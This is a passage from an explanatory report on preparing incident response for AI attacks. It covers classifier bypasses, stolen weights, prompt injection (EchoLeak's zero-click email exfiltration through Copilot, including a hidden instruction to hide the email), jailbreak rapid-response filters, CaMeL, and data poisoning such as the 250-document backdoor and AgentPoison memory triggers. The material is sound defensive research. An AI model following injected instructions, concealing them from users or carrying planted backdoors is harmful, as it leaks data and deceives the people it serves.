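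BlackBerry hired SE Labs, an independent testing company, to retest CylancePROTECT with the original bypass technique and some additional ones. According to BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019), the latest version detected every altered file. But on 7 September 2019, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition, Cylance Smart Antivirus. Both findings can be true, since SE Labs had tested the business product. A playbook can prevent this kind of oversight by listing every product and version that contains the affected model and requiring a separate retest of each.

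The repair probably left related weaknesses in place. The CERT Coordination Center expected the repair to stop the published text from working and to make similar methods harder to find, but thought that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It advised customers to add other layers of detection, such as on email servers. It also advised developers to keep using traditional rules alongside machine learning and to test their models with public attack toolkits.

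The vendor had also encrypted the model and obscured the code, relying partly on its product being hard to understand. Such protection is now weaker. Elze (2026), in *The Defensive Stack is Exposed*, argued that language models are already useful for systematically reverse engineering security products.

### A guarantee bought in advance

Randomized smoothing gives a defender some protection against attacks that nobody has tried yet. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. A small adversarial change has little effect on the result because the noise is much larger.

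Cohen and colleagues proved how large a change the vote can withstand. Let σ be the strength of the noise (its standard deviation), *pA* the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label, and *pB* the probability of the runner-up. No change smaller than the radius *R* can alter the result, where

*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Its value at 0.9 is about 1.28, because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 with a probability of 90 per cent, and its value at 0.1 is about −1.28. If σ = 0.5, *pA* = 0.9 and *pB* = 0.1, then

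*R* = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

The proof assumes the worst classifier that could have produced these votes. When an attacker changes the picture, the noisy copies shift with it. In the worst case with two classes, a change of size *d* reduces the winning label's share from 0.9 to Φ(1.28 − *d*/0.5). For *d* = 0.3, the share is still at least 75 per cent. It can fall to 50 per cent, where the label might lose, only when *d* reaches 0.64. The proof does not depend on how the classifier works or how the attacker searched, so the guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has invented.

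But the guarantee covers only changes with a small L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the brightness values (on a scale from 0 to 1). A radius of 0.64 covers changing one value by up to 163 of the 255 brightness levels, or 100 values by about 16 levels each. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing every one by a single level gives an L2 norm of about 1.52. Hardly anyone would see the difference, yet the change is more than twice the guaranteed radius. It might not fool the classifier, but the guarantee doesn't cover it. The guarantee also doesn't cover rotating a picture or adding text to a file, as in the Cylance case.

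The guarantee also makes the classifier less accurate. Cohen and colleagues measured this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered pictures that the smoothed model labelled correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it labelled correctly and for which no change within the radius can alter the label.

| Radius | Noise σ | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
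|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

More noise gives a larger radius but also hides details the classifier needs. An organisation has to choose how much noise to add before an attack, and it accepts the lower accuracy even when nobody is attacking.

The method also takes computing time. Nobody can calculate *pA* exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, with at most a 0.1 per cent chance of certifying a false radius. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture on 2019 hardware. Returning a label without calculating the radius took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the vote was then too close for the system to return a label for 12 per cent of pictures. With 10,000 copies, this fell to 1 per cent. A plan could send the undecided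 cases to human reviewers, but an attacker can overload the reviewers by creating many pictures that split the vote.

Since then, researchers have made the method easier to add to an existing model. Cohen and colleagues had to train their classifier on noisy pictures. In a later approach, described in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), a separate model first removes the noise, so the developer can keep a classifier trained on ordinary pictures. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses the same approach but lets the noise level differ between inputs. There is still a tradeoff between robustness and accuracy. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), taking five votes instead of one raised certified accuracy on ImageNet but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures.

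### Limiting what a thief can do with stolen weights

After an intruder copies a model's weights, the owner can close the security hole and change the passwords, but cannot get the copy back or stop the thief from running it. The owner can still influence how useful the stolen model is for attacking the one in service. In *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, an exercise from the ATLAS catalogue, a red team (people who attack a system to test it) used the target model and its data to prepare adversarial inputs offline, then sent them to the live service and achieved its goal.

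Replacing the stolen model with a newly trained one is not enough, because attacks carry over easily between models for the same task. Collecting entirely new training data might help, but this is often impractical. Shan and colleagues gave the example of a set of 10,015 pictures of skin lesions that took 20 years to collect. They therefore designed Neo, a system that lets the owner train a replacement on the same data and recognise attacks built on the stolen version.

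Neo prepares versions of the model that agree on ordinary inputs but differ slightly on others. For each version, the owner adds a different set of unrelated, computer-generated pictures to the training data and labels them with the existing classes. For example, one version of an animal classifier might learn to label a certain kind of traffic sign "cat", and another to label it "dog". Real users rarely send such pictures, so they notice little difference, but the extra pictures shift the model's internal boundaries in ways the thief cannot predict.

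After a theft, the owner puts a new version into service and keeps the stolen one as part of a filter. The filter runs each input through both versions and compares the loss for the label chosen by the new version:

difference = loss on the new version − loss on the stolen version.

If a thief tunes a picture until the stolen version labels it a cat with 99.9 per cent confidence, the new version may also label it a cat, but with only 40 per cent confidence. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the confidence, about 0.92 on the new version and 0.001 on the stolen one, so the difference is about 0.92. For an ordinary photograph that both versions recognise with similar confidence, the difference is close to zero. The owner uses ordinary inputs to set the alarm threshold, based on how many false alarms the owner can tolerate.

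Shan and colleagues tested Neo on four image tasks with three attacks. Without the filter, adversarial examples made on a stolen version fooled the next version 86.6 per cent of the time on average. After one theft, the filter caught at least 99.3 per cent of them when set to allow false alarms on 5 per cent of ordinary inputs, and at least 98.9 per cent when set to allow 1 per cent. At the 1 per cent setting, a clinic that classifies 2,000 ordinary pictures a day would wrongly flag 20 of them instead of 100, and very few more attacks would get through.

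A persistent intruder may steal the replacement too and design inputs to fool several versions at once. These inputs fit each version less closely, so they are harder to detect. Shan and colleagues counted how many thefts Neo could withstand before more than 20 per cent of attacks succeeded. The table gives the results for the attack Neo defended against least well, at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent.

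| Task | Accuracy of a standard model | Accuracy with Neo | Thefts survived, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 objects | 92.1% | 91.4% | 7.1 |
| Skin cancer | 83.3% | 82.9% | 7.5 |
| Faces | 99.5% | 99.3% | 7.9 |
| ImageNet | 78.5% | 77.9% | 7.5 |

Against the other two attacks, Neo survived between about 9 and 11 thefts. The best alternative the researchers tried survived fewer than two on average. They also designed attacks to evade Neo. These reduced the number of thefts it survived by at most 1.7 on average, but the researchers warned that someone could probably devise better attacks.

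The design has other limits. To run, the filter needs all the stolen versions, so an intruder who breaks into the server again gets the whole collection. It also slows down with each theft, and after seven, classifying an ImageNet picture took 91 milliseconds instead of 13. The owner also has to know about a theft, because a thief who copies the weights unnoticed can attack the version still in service.

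Shan and colleagues also assumed that the thief could not break the new version just by querying it, because existing defences gave reasonable protection against that. They cited *Blacklight* as one such defence, but Feng and colleagues defeated it a year later. An organisation that wanted to use Neo today would therefore need a stronger query monitor alongside it, perhaps one like Lee and colleagues'.

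Neo also requires preparation before a break-in. The owner must keep the original training data and have enough computing power to train a new version from scratch. Spare versions trained in advance would save time, but only if the owner stores them away from the server that runs the current model. Shan and colleagues tested only image classifiers with a fixed list of labels, so their results are weak evidence of how well Neo would protect a chatbot, which writes free text. Neo also would not stop a thief from using a stolen chatbot to write phishing emails.

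### Copying a model or its data through queries

An attacker can sometimes copy a model without breaking in, by training the copy on the model's answers (model extraction). *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes one method, in which the attacker repeatedly alters earlier queries to find the inputs most useful for training the copy. These queries resemble each other, so the monitors used against adversarial examples can also detect this kind of theft. An attacker who sends thousands of varied, ordinary pictures would be harder to distinguish from a busy customer. The query limits that OWASP recommends slow down both kinds of attacker.

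The quality of an attacker's copy depends on the task. Shan and colleagues tried to imitate stolen versions of their models by querying them, and obtained good copies for the CIFAR-10 and face-recognition tasks. But for skin cancer and ImageNet, fewer than 2 per cent of the attacks they built on the copies worked on the real model. They had only a tenth of the original training data, and an attacker with more might do better.

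Responders can stop an ongoing extraction by restricting the accounts involved, but they can't undo a finished one. The copy then poses much the same problem as a stolen file, because the attacker can use it to prepare adversarial examples in private. Chen and colleagues' monitor can't detect that preparation, so they recommended combining the monitor with a form of adversarial training designed to resist attacks built on other models.

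Training data can also leak through queries, by model inversion or membership inference. Removing a patient's record and retraining the model protects against future queries, but an attacker keeps whatever they have already learned. Stolen weights make this worse because the thief can query the model on their own hardware, with no query limit and no log. If the model was trained on personal records, a playbook for stolen weights should bring in privacy and legal staff immediately, even when the intruder never touched the database that held those records.

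## What can be prepared for prompt injection and jailbreaks?

No patch eliminates prompt injection or jailbreaks, so developers have to plan to limit what a successful attack can do and to respond quickly to each new wording. Either attack can be an ordinary sentence that works on the first try, whereas fooling an image classifier usually takes a long mathematical search. An attack on a language model can also do more damage, because the model may be able to read a company's files and send its email, while a classifier only returns a label.

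### Why there is no patch

Engineers can repair most software vulnerabilities by changing the faulty code. They did this with SQL injection, an older attack that looks much like prompt injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a shop's website builds a command by adding whatever the visitor types to "find the orders of the customer named". In an SQL injection, the visitor types SQL instead of a name, and the database runs it.

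The fix is a parameterised query. The website sends the command with an empty slot for the name, and sends the visitor's text separately. The command is already set, so the database treats anything in the slot as a name, even if the visitor typed valid SQL.

Language models have no separate slot for outside text. David C explained why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025. A developer puts instructions and outside text into a single prompt. The model processes all of it as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the applicant has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, both requests are part of the text so far.

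Developers can put tags around outside text, or train the model to prioritize the operator's instructions. Both make an injection less likely to succeed, but neither creates the strict separation between commands and data that a database has. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" helps even less, since attackers can reword them.

David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a program that someone with little authority tricks into using its greater authority on their behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". A developer should therefore assume that anyone whose text the model reads might gain control of every tool the model can use. If an organisation can't accept that risk, it may have to do the job without a language model.

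Jailbreaks would remain a problem even if someone found a way to separate instructions from data. A chatbot's user is entitled to give it instructions, so the model has to detect requests the developer forbids, however the user words them. Retraining the model to refuse one wording does not guarantee that it will refuse another.

The eradication step in a playbook therefore can't remove the underlying weakness. Responders can delete a malicious email, close the route by which data left, and update a filter to detect the attack, but they have to put the system back into service knowing that another injection could work.

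### Containment by type of system

Responders first need to know whether the user is the attacker or the victim. According to TechInformed, Microsoft's playbook for prompt abuse distinguishes three cases: a user tries to override the system's rules, someone writes prompts to extract the full contents of sensitive files, or someone hides instructions in a document, web page, email or chat. Suspending the user's account removes the attacker in the first case, but in the third it locks out an innocent employee and leaves the malicious document where a colleague's assistant can still read it.

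The table sets CoSAI's containment measures for each type of system beside the service that users would lose.

| System | Containment | Service lost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | Block the attacker's account; add an emergency filter | Answers to some harmless questions |
| Chatbot with memory | Isolate the session; reset the memory; delete the conversation history | Saved preferences and unfinished work |
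| System that retrieves documents | Quarantine the suspect source; check what the system retrieves | Answers that depend on that source |
| Agent with tools | Disable tools; reduce permissions; require extra authorisation | Actions that staff must now carry out themselves |

A plain chatbot can only produce text, so a filter is often enough. CoSAI also suggests lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. This makes the model more predictable, but if the harmful answer is the most likely one, the model will give it more often.

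In a chatbot with memory, an injection can persist after the user closes the session. A full reset removes it but also deletes everything the user wanted the system to remember. If the system records when it saved each memory, responders can restore the entries from before the attack and set the later ones aside for review.

When a company quarantines a source from which its AI system retrieves documents, users may not notice that information is missing. For example, if the source is the mailbox where suppliers announce their prices, an employee who asks which suppliers have become more expensive may get a confident answer based on old contracts. The system should therefore display a notice that a source is offline, which the company can write in advance.

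Agents need the most planning because they can act before anyone notices a problem. To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs a way to get text in, an agent with access to private data, and a way to get the data out. Responders can stop the theft by removing any one of these. For the bank assistant that drafts replies to customers, blocking incoming mail would end the service, and removing access to account records would leave it unable to answer most questions. Removing only its ability to send is usually the least disruptive choice, because staff can still read each draft and send it themselves. But the bank also has to block every other way out, including any web address the assistant can open.

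Responders should restrict a compromised agent by revoking its keys and permissions. Adding "do not send email" to its instructions is much weaker, because an attacker may be able to override that instruction. David C recommends safeguards like revocation, which work regardless of what the model writes. Revoking a key doesn't undo messages the agent has already sent, and it may not cancel tasks the agent has scheduled in other systems, so the playbook needs a separate step for each.

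The same separation between the model and its permissions helps with detection. An attacker usually has to refine an injection, so David C advises operators to watch for failed attempts to use tools. If a bank's assistant opens an email and then tries to use a payment tool it was never given, the bank is warned before any money moves.

CoSAI recommends restoring service in phases. An agent could first regain the ability to read internal documents, then to draft messages, and only later to send them. If the agent also retrieves documents, responders need to contain both its tools and its document store, because disabling the tools leaves the malicious text in the store.

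### EchoLeak, from report to repair

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches an employee's mail and files to answer questions. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found that an outsider could use it to steal confidential information by sending the employee a single email. They called the vulnerability EchoLeak and reported it privately to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the case from public information.

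The attack was "zero-click", meaning the victim didn't have to open a link. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the attacker's email together with internal documents. It followed instructions in the email and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software tried to load the image, and this request carried the details to the attacker.

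Microsoft had three safeguards against this, and the attack got past them all.

| Safeguard | Why it failed | A stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for injected instructions | The email read like a normal request to its human recipient | Keep outside mail apart from internal documents |
| A filter that removes outside links from answers | It recognised one way of writing a link but missed another | Allow only a fixed set of safe formats |
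| A list of sites from which images may load | A Microsoft Teams service on the list could fetch other addresses | Exclude services that pass on requests |

The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email in its answer. The employee would have seen at most a broken image, so a playbook triggered by user complaints might never have been started. To trace a leak like this, investigators need logs of the documents Copilot retrieved for each answer and the addresses the employee's software contacted.

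Microsoft took about five months to fix the vulnerability. Adir Gruss, Aim Security's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2025) that this was on the "(very) high side", partly because the vulnerability was so new that it took time to bring in the right Microsoft teams and explain it to them. Microsoft tried a fix in April but found further problems in May. It made the final repair on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install.

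Aim Security held back its findings until 11 June, when the vulnerability also received a public entry as CVE-2025-32711, an identifier that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. According to The Decoder, Microsoft said that it was adding more layers of defence and that the flaw had affected no customers. The entry in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, records no exploitation, but it includes an assessment from the US agency CISA that attackers could automate the attack and that its technical impact was "total".

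Microsoft took five months to repair a flaw that, as far as anyone knew, only Aim's researchers had found. The same delay would be disastrous during an actual theft, and preparation could have shortened it. A playbook can name the teams responsible for the model, the search system, the display of answers and the list of permitted sites, so that nobody has to identify them after a report arrives. It can also include a temporary measure, such as stopping Copilot from displaying images from outside the company. Employees would have lost a minor convenience, and the zero-click version of the attack would have failed. Microsoft would still have needed the full repair, because an employee could have clicked on a malicious link.

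Reddy and Gujral propose a more thorough separation, in which Copilot answers from internal sources by default and uses outside mail only when the employee explicitly asks. They report that Microsoft introduced options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. The drawback of excluding outside mail is that a lawyer who asks for a summary of a dispute would get one without the other side's letters. Reddy and Gujral also rated eight defences against each step of the attack. They expected strict limits on network requests to block the final theft, and expected separating the text in the prompt to be insufficient on its own. The ratings are informed judgements, because Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments and had no access to Microsoft's filters.

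Microsoft (2025) described its defences a month after the disclosure. They included marking untrusted text, detecting injections, asking users for consent, and blocking known methods of getting data out. Blocking these methods doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but it doesn't cover methods that nobody has found yet.

In June 2026, the security company Varonis published *SearchLeak*, which describes another way to steal data through Copilot. The chain combined an injection with two conventional web vulnerabilities and could expose emails, meeting details and files. The victim had to click a link once, but The Next Web explains that the link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, so ordinary link filters were unlikely to flag it. SearchLeak shows that repairing one chain may not protect against the next. It doesn't show that the 2025 repair failed, because EchoLeak had delivered its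 instructions by email rather than through a link. Microsoft now advises developers to assume that indirect injection is inevitable and to design their systems to contain it.

### Rapid response to a new jailbreak

A company can disable an agent's tools, but a jailbreak may need only the chatbot's ability to answer. Once users start sharing a working jailbreak, the developer needs a way to block it without shutting down the service. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested a procedure that a developer could prepare for this.

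1. Staff or monitoring software find a few harmful answers and save the prompts that produced them.
2. A language model summarises how each prompt works, then writes many similar prompts that ask for other harmful things. The researchers call this "jailbreak proliferation".
3. Engineers train a filter on the original jailbreaks, the new variants and a collection of harmless prompts.
4. They adjust the filter's threshold so that it doesn't refuse many more harmless requests than before.
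5. The filter goes into service and checks each prompt before the main model answers it.

The second step matters because a filter trained on one example may learn to recognise accidental details, such as the particular crime the user asked about. If the developer trains it on a thousand prompts that use the same trick for different purposes, it is more likely to learn to recognise the trick, because that is what the prompts have in common.

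Peng and colleagues tried the procedure on six types of jailbreak and three language models, generating about 1,000 variants of each type. They tested the filter on new prompts of the same kind and on altered versions it had not been trained on. For example, one type disguised a harmful request with a code. They trained the filter on simple letter substitution and numerical character codes, then tested it on Morse code.

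With just one observed example of each type of attack, the retrained filter cut the success rate of similar attacks by 99.6 per cent on average, and that of the altered versions by 93.6 per cent. Much of this reduction came from the variants. Without them, an average of 12 per cent of attacks across both groups still succeeded, compared with about 1.3 per cent when the researchers used the full number of variants.

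They also compared retraining with four simpler methods. In one, a language model wrote text patterns for blocking the attacks. Written from one example of each type of attack, these patterns cut the success of similar attacks by a factor of more than 15, but they did much less well on altered versions. This is a good argument for retraining, although a developer might still use text patterns for the first few hours because they are easy to install and remove.

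A reduction of 93.6 per cent may still leave a determined attacker with good odds. Suppose an altered jailbreak originally worked half the time. After the repair it would work 3.2 per cent of the time. If each attempt were independent, someone who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.968¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96.

If the service suspended the account after five blocked attempts, the probability would fall to 1 − 0.968⁵, or about 15 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker can open more accounts, but the calculation shows why a playbook should combine the new filter with limits on repeated attempts.

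The procedure also depends on somebody noticing the first harmful answers. Peng and colleagues assumed that a developer could identify them afterwards, though too late to stop them from reaching the user. They recommend monitoring, rewarding people who report jailbreaks, and preparing to train, test and release a new filter quickly. If a jailbreak produces 20 harmful answers an hour, a developer who takes six hours to find and block it will let through 120, compared with 2,400 for a developer who takes five days.

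Whether 120 is tolerable depends on what the answers contain. Rapid response suits cases where each failure does little harm, or where a criminal would need a long series of answers. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response alone may be inadequate if a single answer could directly cause serious harm.

The researchers also acknowledge that attackers who learn how the procedure works might design jailbreaks to exploit it. They chose the altered versions in their test in advance, so the results don't measure how well the filter would hold up against someone actively trying to defeat it.

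### What the filters cost

A filter can wrongly block harmless requests. All five methods that Peng and colleagues tested raised the refusal rate on a public collection of ordinary ChatGPT prompts. Retraining the filter raised it least, but this may be partly because the researchers had trained the filter on prompts from the same collection. A developer's own users may write differently, and on a busy service even a small increase in refusals affects many people. A playbook should therefore include a test on the service's own traffic and a way to restore the previous filter.

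Filters also need computing power. The one in the experiment had about 8 billion parameters, or weights. The computation needed to read a prompt grows roughly in proportion to a model's size, so the filter would roughly double that computation for a main model of the same size and add about 11 per cent for a 70-billion-parameter model. The increase in total computation would be smaller in both cases, because the main model also has to write the answer.

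Checking the answer as well as the prompt can catch jailbreaks that the first filter misses, but it requires more computing and may delay the reply. Anthropic took this approach in 2025 with its Constitutional Classifiers. It trains them on examples that a language model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content, so training can begin before anyone has seen an attack. OpenAI has applied a related method to prompt injection, using an automated attacker to search for injections that work on its browser agent and then training the agent to resist them. Both companies now do much of the work in Peng and colleagues' procedure before an incident, but they still need a way to respond to attacks that their generated examples didn't cover.

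### Designs that limit a successful injection

Some developers accept that the model will sometimes follow malicious text and design the rest of the system so that this does little harm. David C cites a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. A stranger who emails a bank can't make payments from its accounts, so an assistant reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

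The rule is safe but restrictive, because useful assistants often have to combine a stranger's text with the owner's privileges. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich designed in 2025, allows some of these combinations under tighter control. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it as an example of the "dual LLM" pattern, in which one language model plans the task without seeing untrusted text and another reads that text but can't use tools.

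Suppose an employee asks an assistant to send a report to the address in Anna's latest email. A planning model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the email, extract the address and send the report there. A second model then reads the email and returns an address. If someone has added "also forward the payroll file" to the email, the file isn't forwarded, because the program has no step for that and the model reading the email can't add one.

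An attacker might still get the second model to return a false address. CaMeL therefore keeps a record of where each piece of data came from. Before the program uses a tool, ordinary software checks this record against the organisation's rules. For example, a rule might allow confidential reports to go only to addresses in the company directory. If the address fails the check, the system can refuse or ask the employee.

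*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares this with sandboxing, in which an organisation restricts what the whole program can do. A sandbox that permits email also permits a plausible email containing stolen data. CaMeL can allow one email and block another based on where their contents and addresses came from. It doesn't have to recognise the injection's wording, so it should hold up better against new wordings.

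*Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that CaMeL was much more secure than three simpler defences on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that includes injection attacks. The simpler defences were giving the agent only the tools it needs, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after that text. CaMeL made the agent less useful, but the loss was "comparatively modest".

How much an organisation gives up by using CaMeL will depend on what it wants the agent to do. CaMeL suits tasks whose steps the planning model can set out in advance. It is a poor fit for a request such as "do whatever the client asks in this email", because the untrusted text is supposed to determine the steps. Somebody also has to write the rules. If the rules are too strict, employees will constantly be asked for approval and may start to give it without reading the requests.

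The software that runs the plans also has weaknesses. CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL*, some features inherited from Python make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow. The paper proposes a purpose-built language with simpler conditions and limits on repeated steps.

With a design like CaMeL, incident responders can restrict some of an agent's actions without disabling all its tools. If an attacker finds a gap in the rules for sending files, the team can require approval for all outgoing files while the agent continues to search documents and update calendars. The saved plan and the record of data sources also help the team work out what went wrong.

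But these rules restrict only what the system does with its tools. A malicious document can still contain false figures, and the model may repeat them in a summary that a manager then acts on. CaMeL also offers little protection against a jailbreak, because the harmful request comes from the user, whose instructions the planning model is supposed to follow.

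## What can be prepared for data poisoning?

False data can do harm even when an AI system's tools are well protected. Data poisoning is usually finished long before anyone notices, so responders have to work out when the bad data arrived, what it affected and how far back they must go to find a clean version. Whether they can do this depends largely on which records and copies the organisation kept.

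### Where the poison can be

An attacker can poison both the data a language model is trained on and the data it uses once in service. The model first learns from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Once in service, the model may also retrieve documents from a store, and an AI agent may keep notes in its own memory.

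| Poisoned data | Who could plant it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Anyone who can publish or edit web pages | Remove the documents and train a new model, or return to an older one |
| Fine-tuning data | A contractor, a data supplier, or a user whose chats the developer reuses | Return to the pretrained model and repeat the fine-tuning on clean data |
| Document store | Anyone whose documents the system indexes | Delete the documents and rebuild the search index |
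| Agent memory | A user, or the writer of a text that the agent reads | Delete the false entries or restore an earlier copy |

Unlike poisoned training data, a poisoned document in a document store doesn't change the model's weights, so it can be deleted in seconds once somebody finds it. Finding it can be difficult, though. If a supplier's product sheet falsely claims that a part is safe at 200 degrees, a filter for injected instructions won't catch it, because the sheet contains no instructions.

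CoSAI has sample playbooks for three published attacks on document stores and memories. In one of these, Poison-RAG, the attacker changes the descriptive tags of items in a catalogue so that a recommendation system promotes obscure items or neglects popular ones. In another, AgentPoison, the attacker plants a few entries in an agent's memory or document store and tunes a trigger phrase so that any request containing it retrieves those entries. The 2024 AgentPoison paper reports an average success rate above 80 per cent with fewer than one entry in a thousand poisoned.

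In MINJA, an attacker without direct access to an agent's memory words requests so that the agent itself saves a misleading record. All the agent's users share that memory, so when another user asks something similar, the agent retrieves the record and follows it. An investigator who looks for unauthorised changes to the database will find none, because the agent made every entry in the normal way.

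To trace such an attack, the organisation needs a log of which user's conversation led to each memory entry. The log should also show which older entries the agent had read at the time, because the agent may write a new entry based on a false one. If responders then delete only the original, the error survives in the later entry.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

Developers used to take some comfort from the size of pretraining datasets. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent, and so would have to plant far more documents to attack a larger model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents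 at random through the training data.

The researchers wanted a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers measured the backdoor's effect by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. An increase in perplexity of more than 50 after the trigger meant visibly worse text.

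The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. The largest model was as vulnerable as the smallest, although its training data included more than 20 times as much clean text.

An alarm based on the share of suspicious data would therefore give developers of large models very little protection. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table compares this total with the number of suspicious tokens needed to set off an alarm at 0.1 per cent of the training tokens.

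| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to set off the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 7,100 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |

An attacker could plant about 620 times as many documents as necessary in the larger dataset before the alarm went off, compared with 29 times in the smaller one. A developer could lower the threshold to 0.00016 per cent, but garbled pages that nobody planted are common on the web and would set off the alarm constantly. Counting documents that share an odd feature makes more sense. If 50 pages from unrelated websites all contain the same strange phrase, somebody should look at them regardless of the dataset's size.

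The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

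The researchers chose gibberish because it is easy to measure and fairly harmless. Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautioned that the same pattern might not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Anthropic also considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the documents first and the defender can then inspect the dataset and the finished model. The defender loses this advantage if the developer deletes the dataset after training or never recorded where its documents came from.

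### Freezing, copying and dating

CoSAI's sample playbook for training data ends once an analyst has assessed the anomalies, so a team has to write the remaining steps itself. Suppose a software company retrains a coding assistant weekly on code from contractors and volunteers, and a customer reports that the assistant leaves out the password check whenever a file contains a certain comment.

The company should first stop the weekly training and the automatic collection of new code. It should also stop deleting old backups, a step that is easy to forget. Many organisations delete backups on a timer, and the last clean one may expire while the team is still discussing the customer's report. Meanwhile, the company can block requests that contain the comment, or put an earlier version of the assistant back into service.

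Next, the team copies the evidence. It needs the dataset exactly as each training run used it, including the order of the data, along with the training code and settings, every saved version of the model, and the records of who supplied what. It also needs the customer's exact input, because some tracing tools can't work without it.

To find out when the poisoned data entered training, engineers can try the trigger on saved versions of the model. If there are 16 weekly versions and the newest is faulty, they can test one in the middle, then one halfway through whichever half must contain the change, and so on. Four tests are enough to find the first faulty version, provided that the backdoor stayed active once it appeared.

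A version that passes the test may still have learned from dozens of poisoned documents. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the gibberish backdoor appeared only after a model had seen between 100 and 250 of them. The first faulty version therefore gives only the latest date on which poisoned documents could have started to arrive, and the team has to check earlier deliveries from the same supplier to find the true date.

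The date of the poisoning determines whether the organisation still has a clean copy to restore. Suppose somebody poisoned a document store 20 days before the attack was discovered, and the organisation keeps daily snapshots for 14 days. The last clean snapshot expired about six days before the discovery, so restoring any of the remaining ones would bring the poisoned data back.

To be safe, a company has to keep snapshots for longer than an attack is likely to go unnoticed. Daily snapshots for 12 weeks would require 84 copies. Keeping 14 daily copies and then one a week for ten more weeks would cover the same period with 24. In the example, the newest clean copy would be between 20 and 27 days old. Restoring it would lose up to a week of good documents from before the attack, as well as everything added since. A log of additions would let staff check those documents and put the good ones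 back.

Material from the web is harder to date, because the page may have changed since the developer copied it. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens in a training dataset by editing articles shortly before one of Wikipedia's scheduled snapshots. Volunteers might remove the edits within minutes, but the dataset would keep them, so investigators have to examine the stored copy as well as the live page.

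### A real case from 2020

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue describes a poisoning incident in which investigators got most of their evidence from the files themselves. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malicious software used to lock a victim's files and demand payment. They found that many samples of it had appeared on a popular virus-sharing platform within a short time. Security vendors train their detectors on data from such platforms.

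The researchers then compared the samples. The text inside the files matched, the code was between 74 and 98 per cent similar, and every file had the same compile time, the moment when a programmer's code becomes a working program. Real variants of a ransomware family would normally have different compile times. The researchers concluded that someone had taken one original and used metame, a tool that automatically rewrites a program's code, to produce many variants. Some of the variants didn't run, but vendors still classified them as ransomware.

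The investigation established how someone had made the files, but not who did it or how much any vendor's detector changed. The first clue came from counting reports, and later ones came from information the platform had stored with each file. A company that keeps only the contents and label of each training example would have had no upload dates to compare.

### Tracing an attack to its training data

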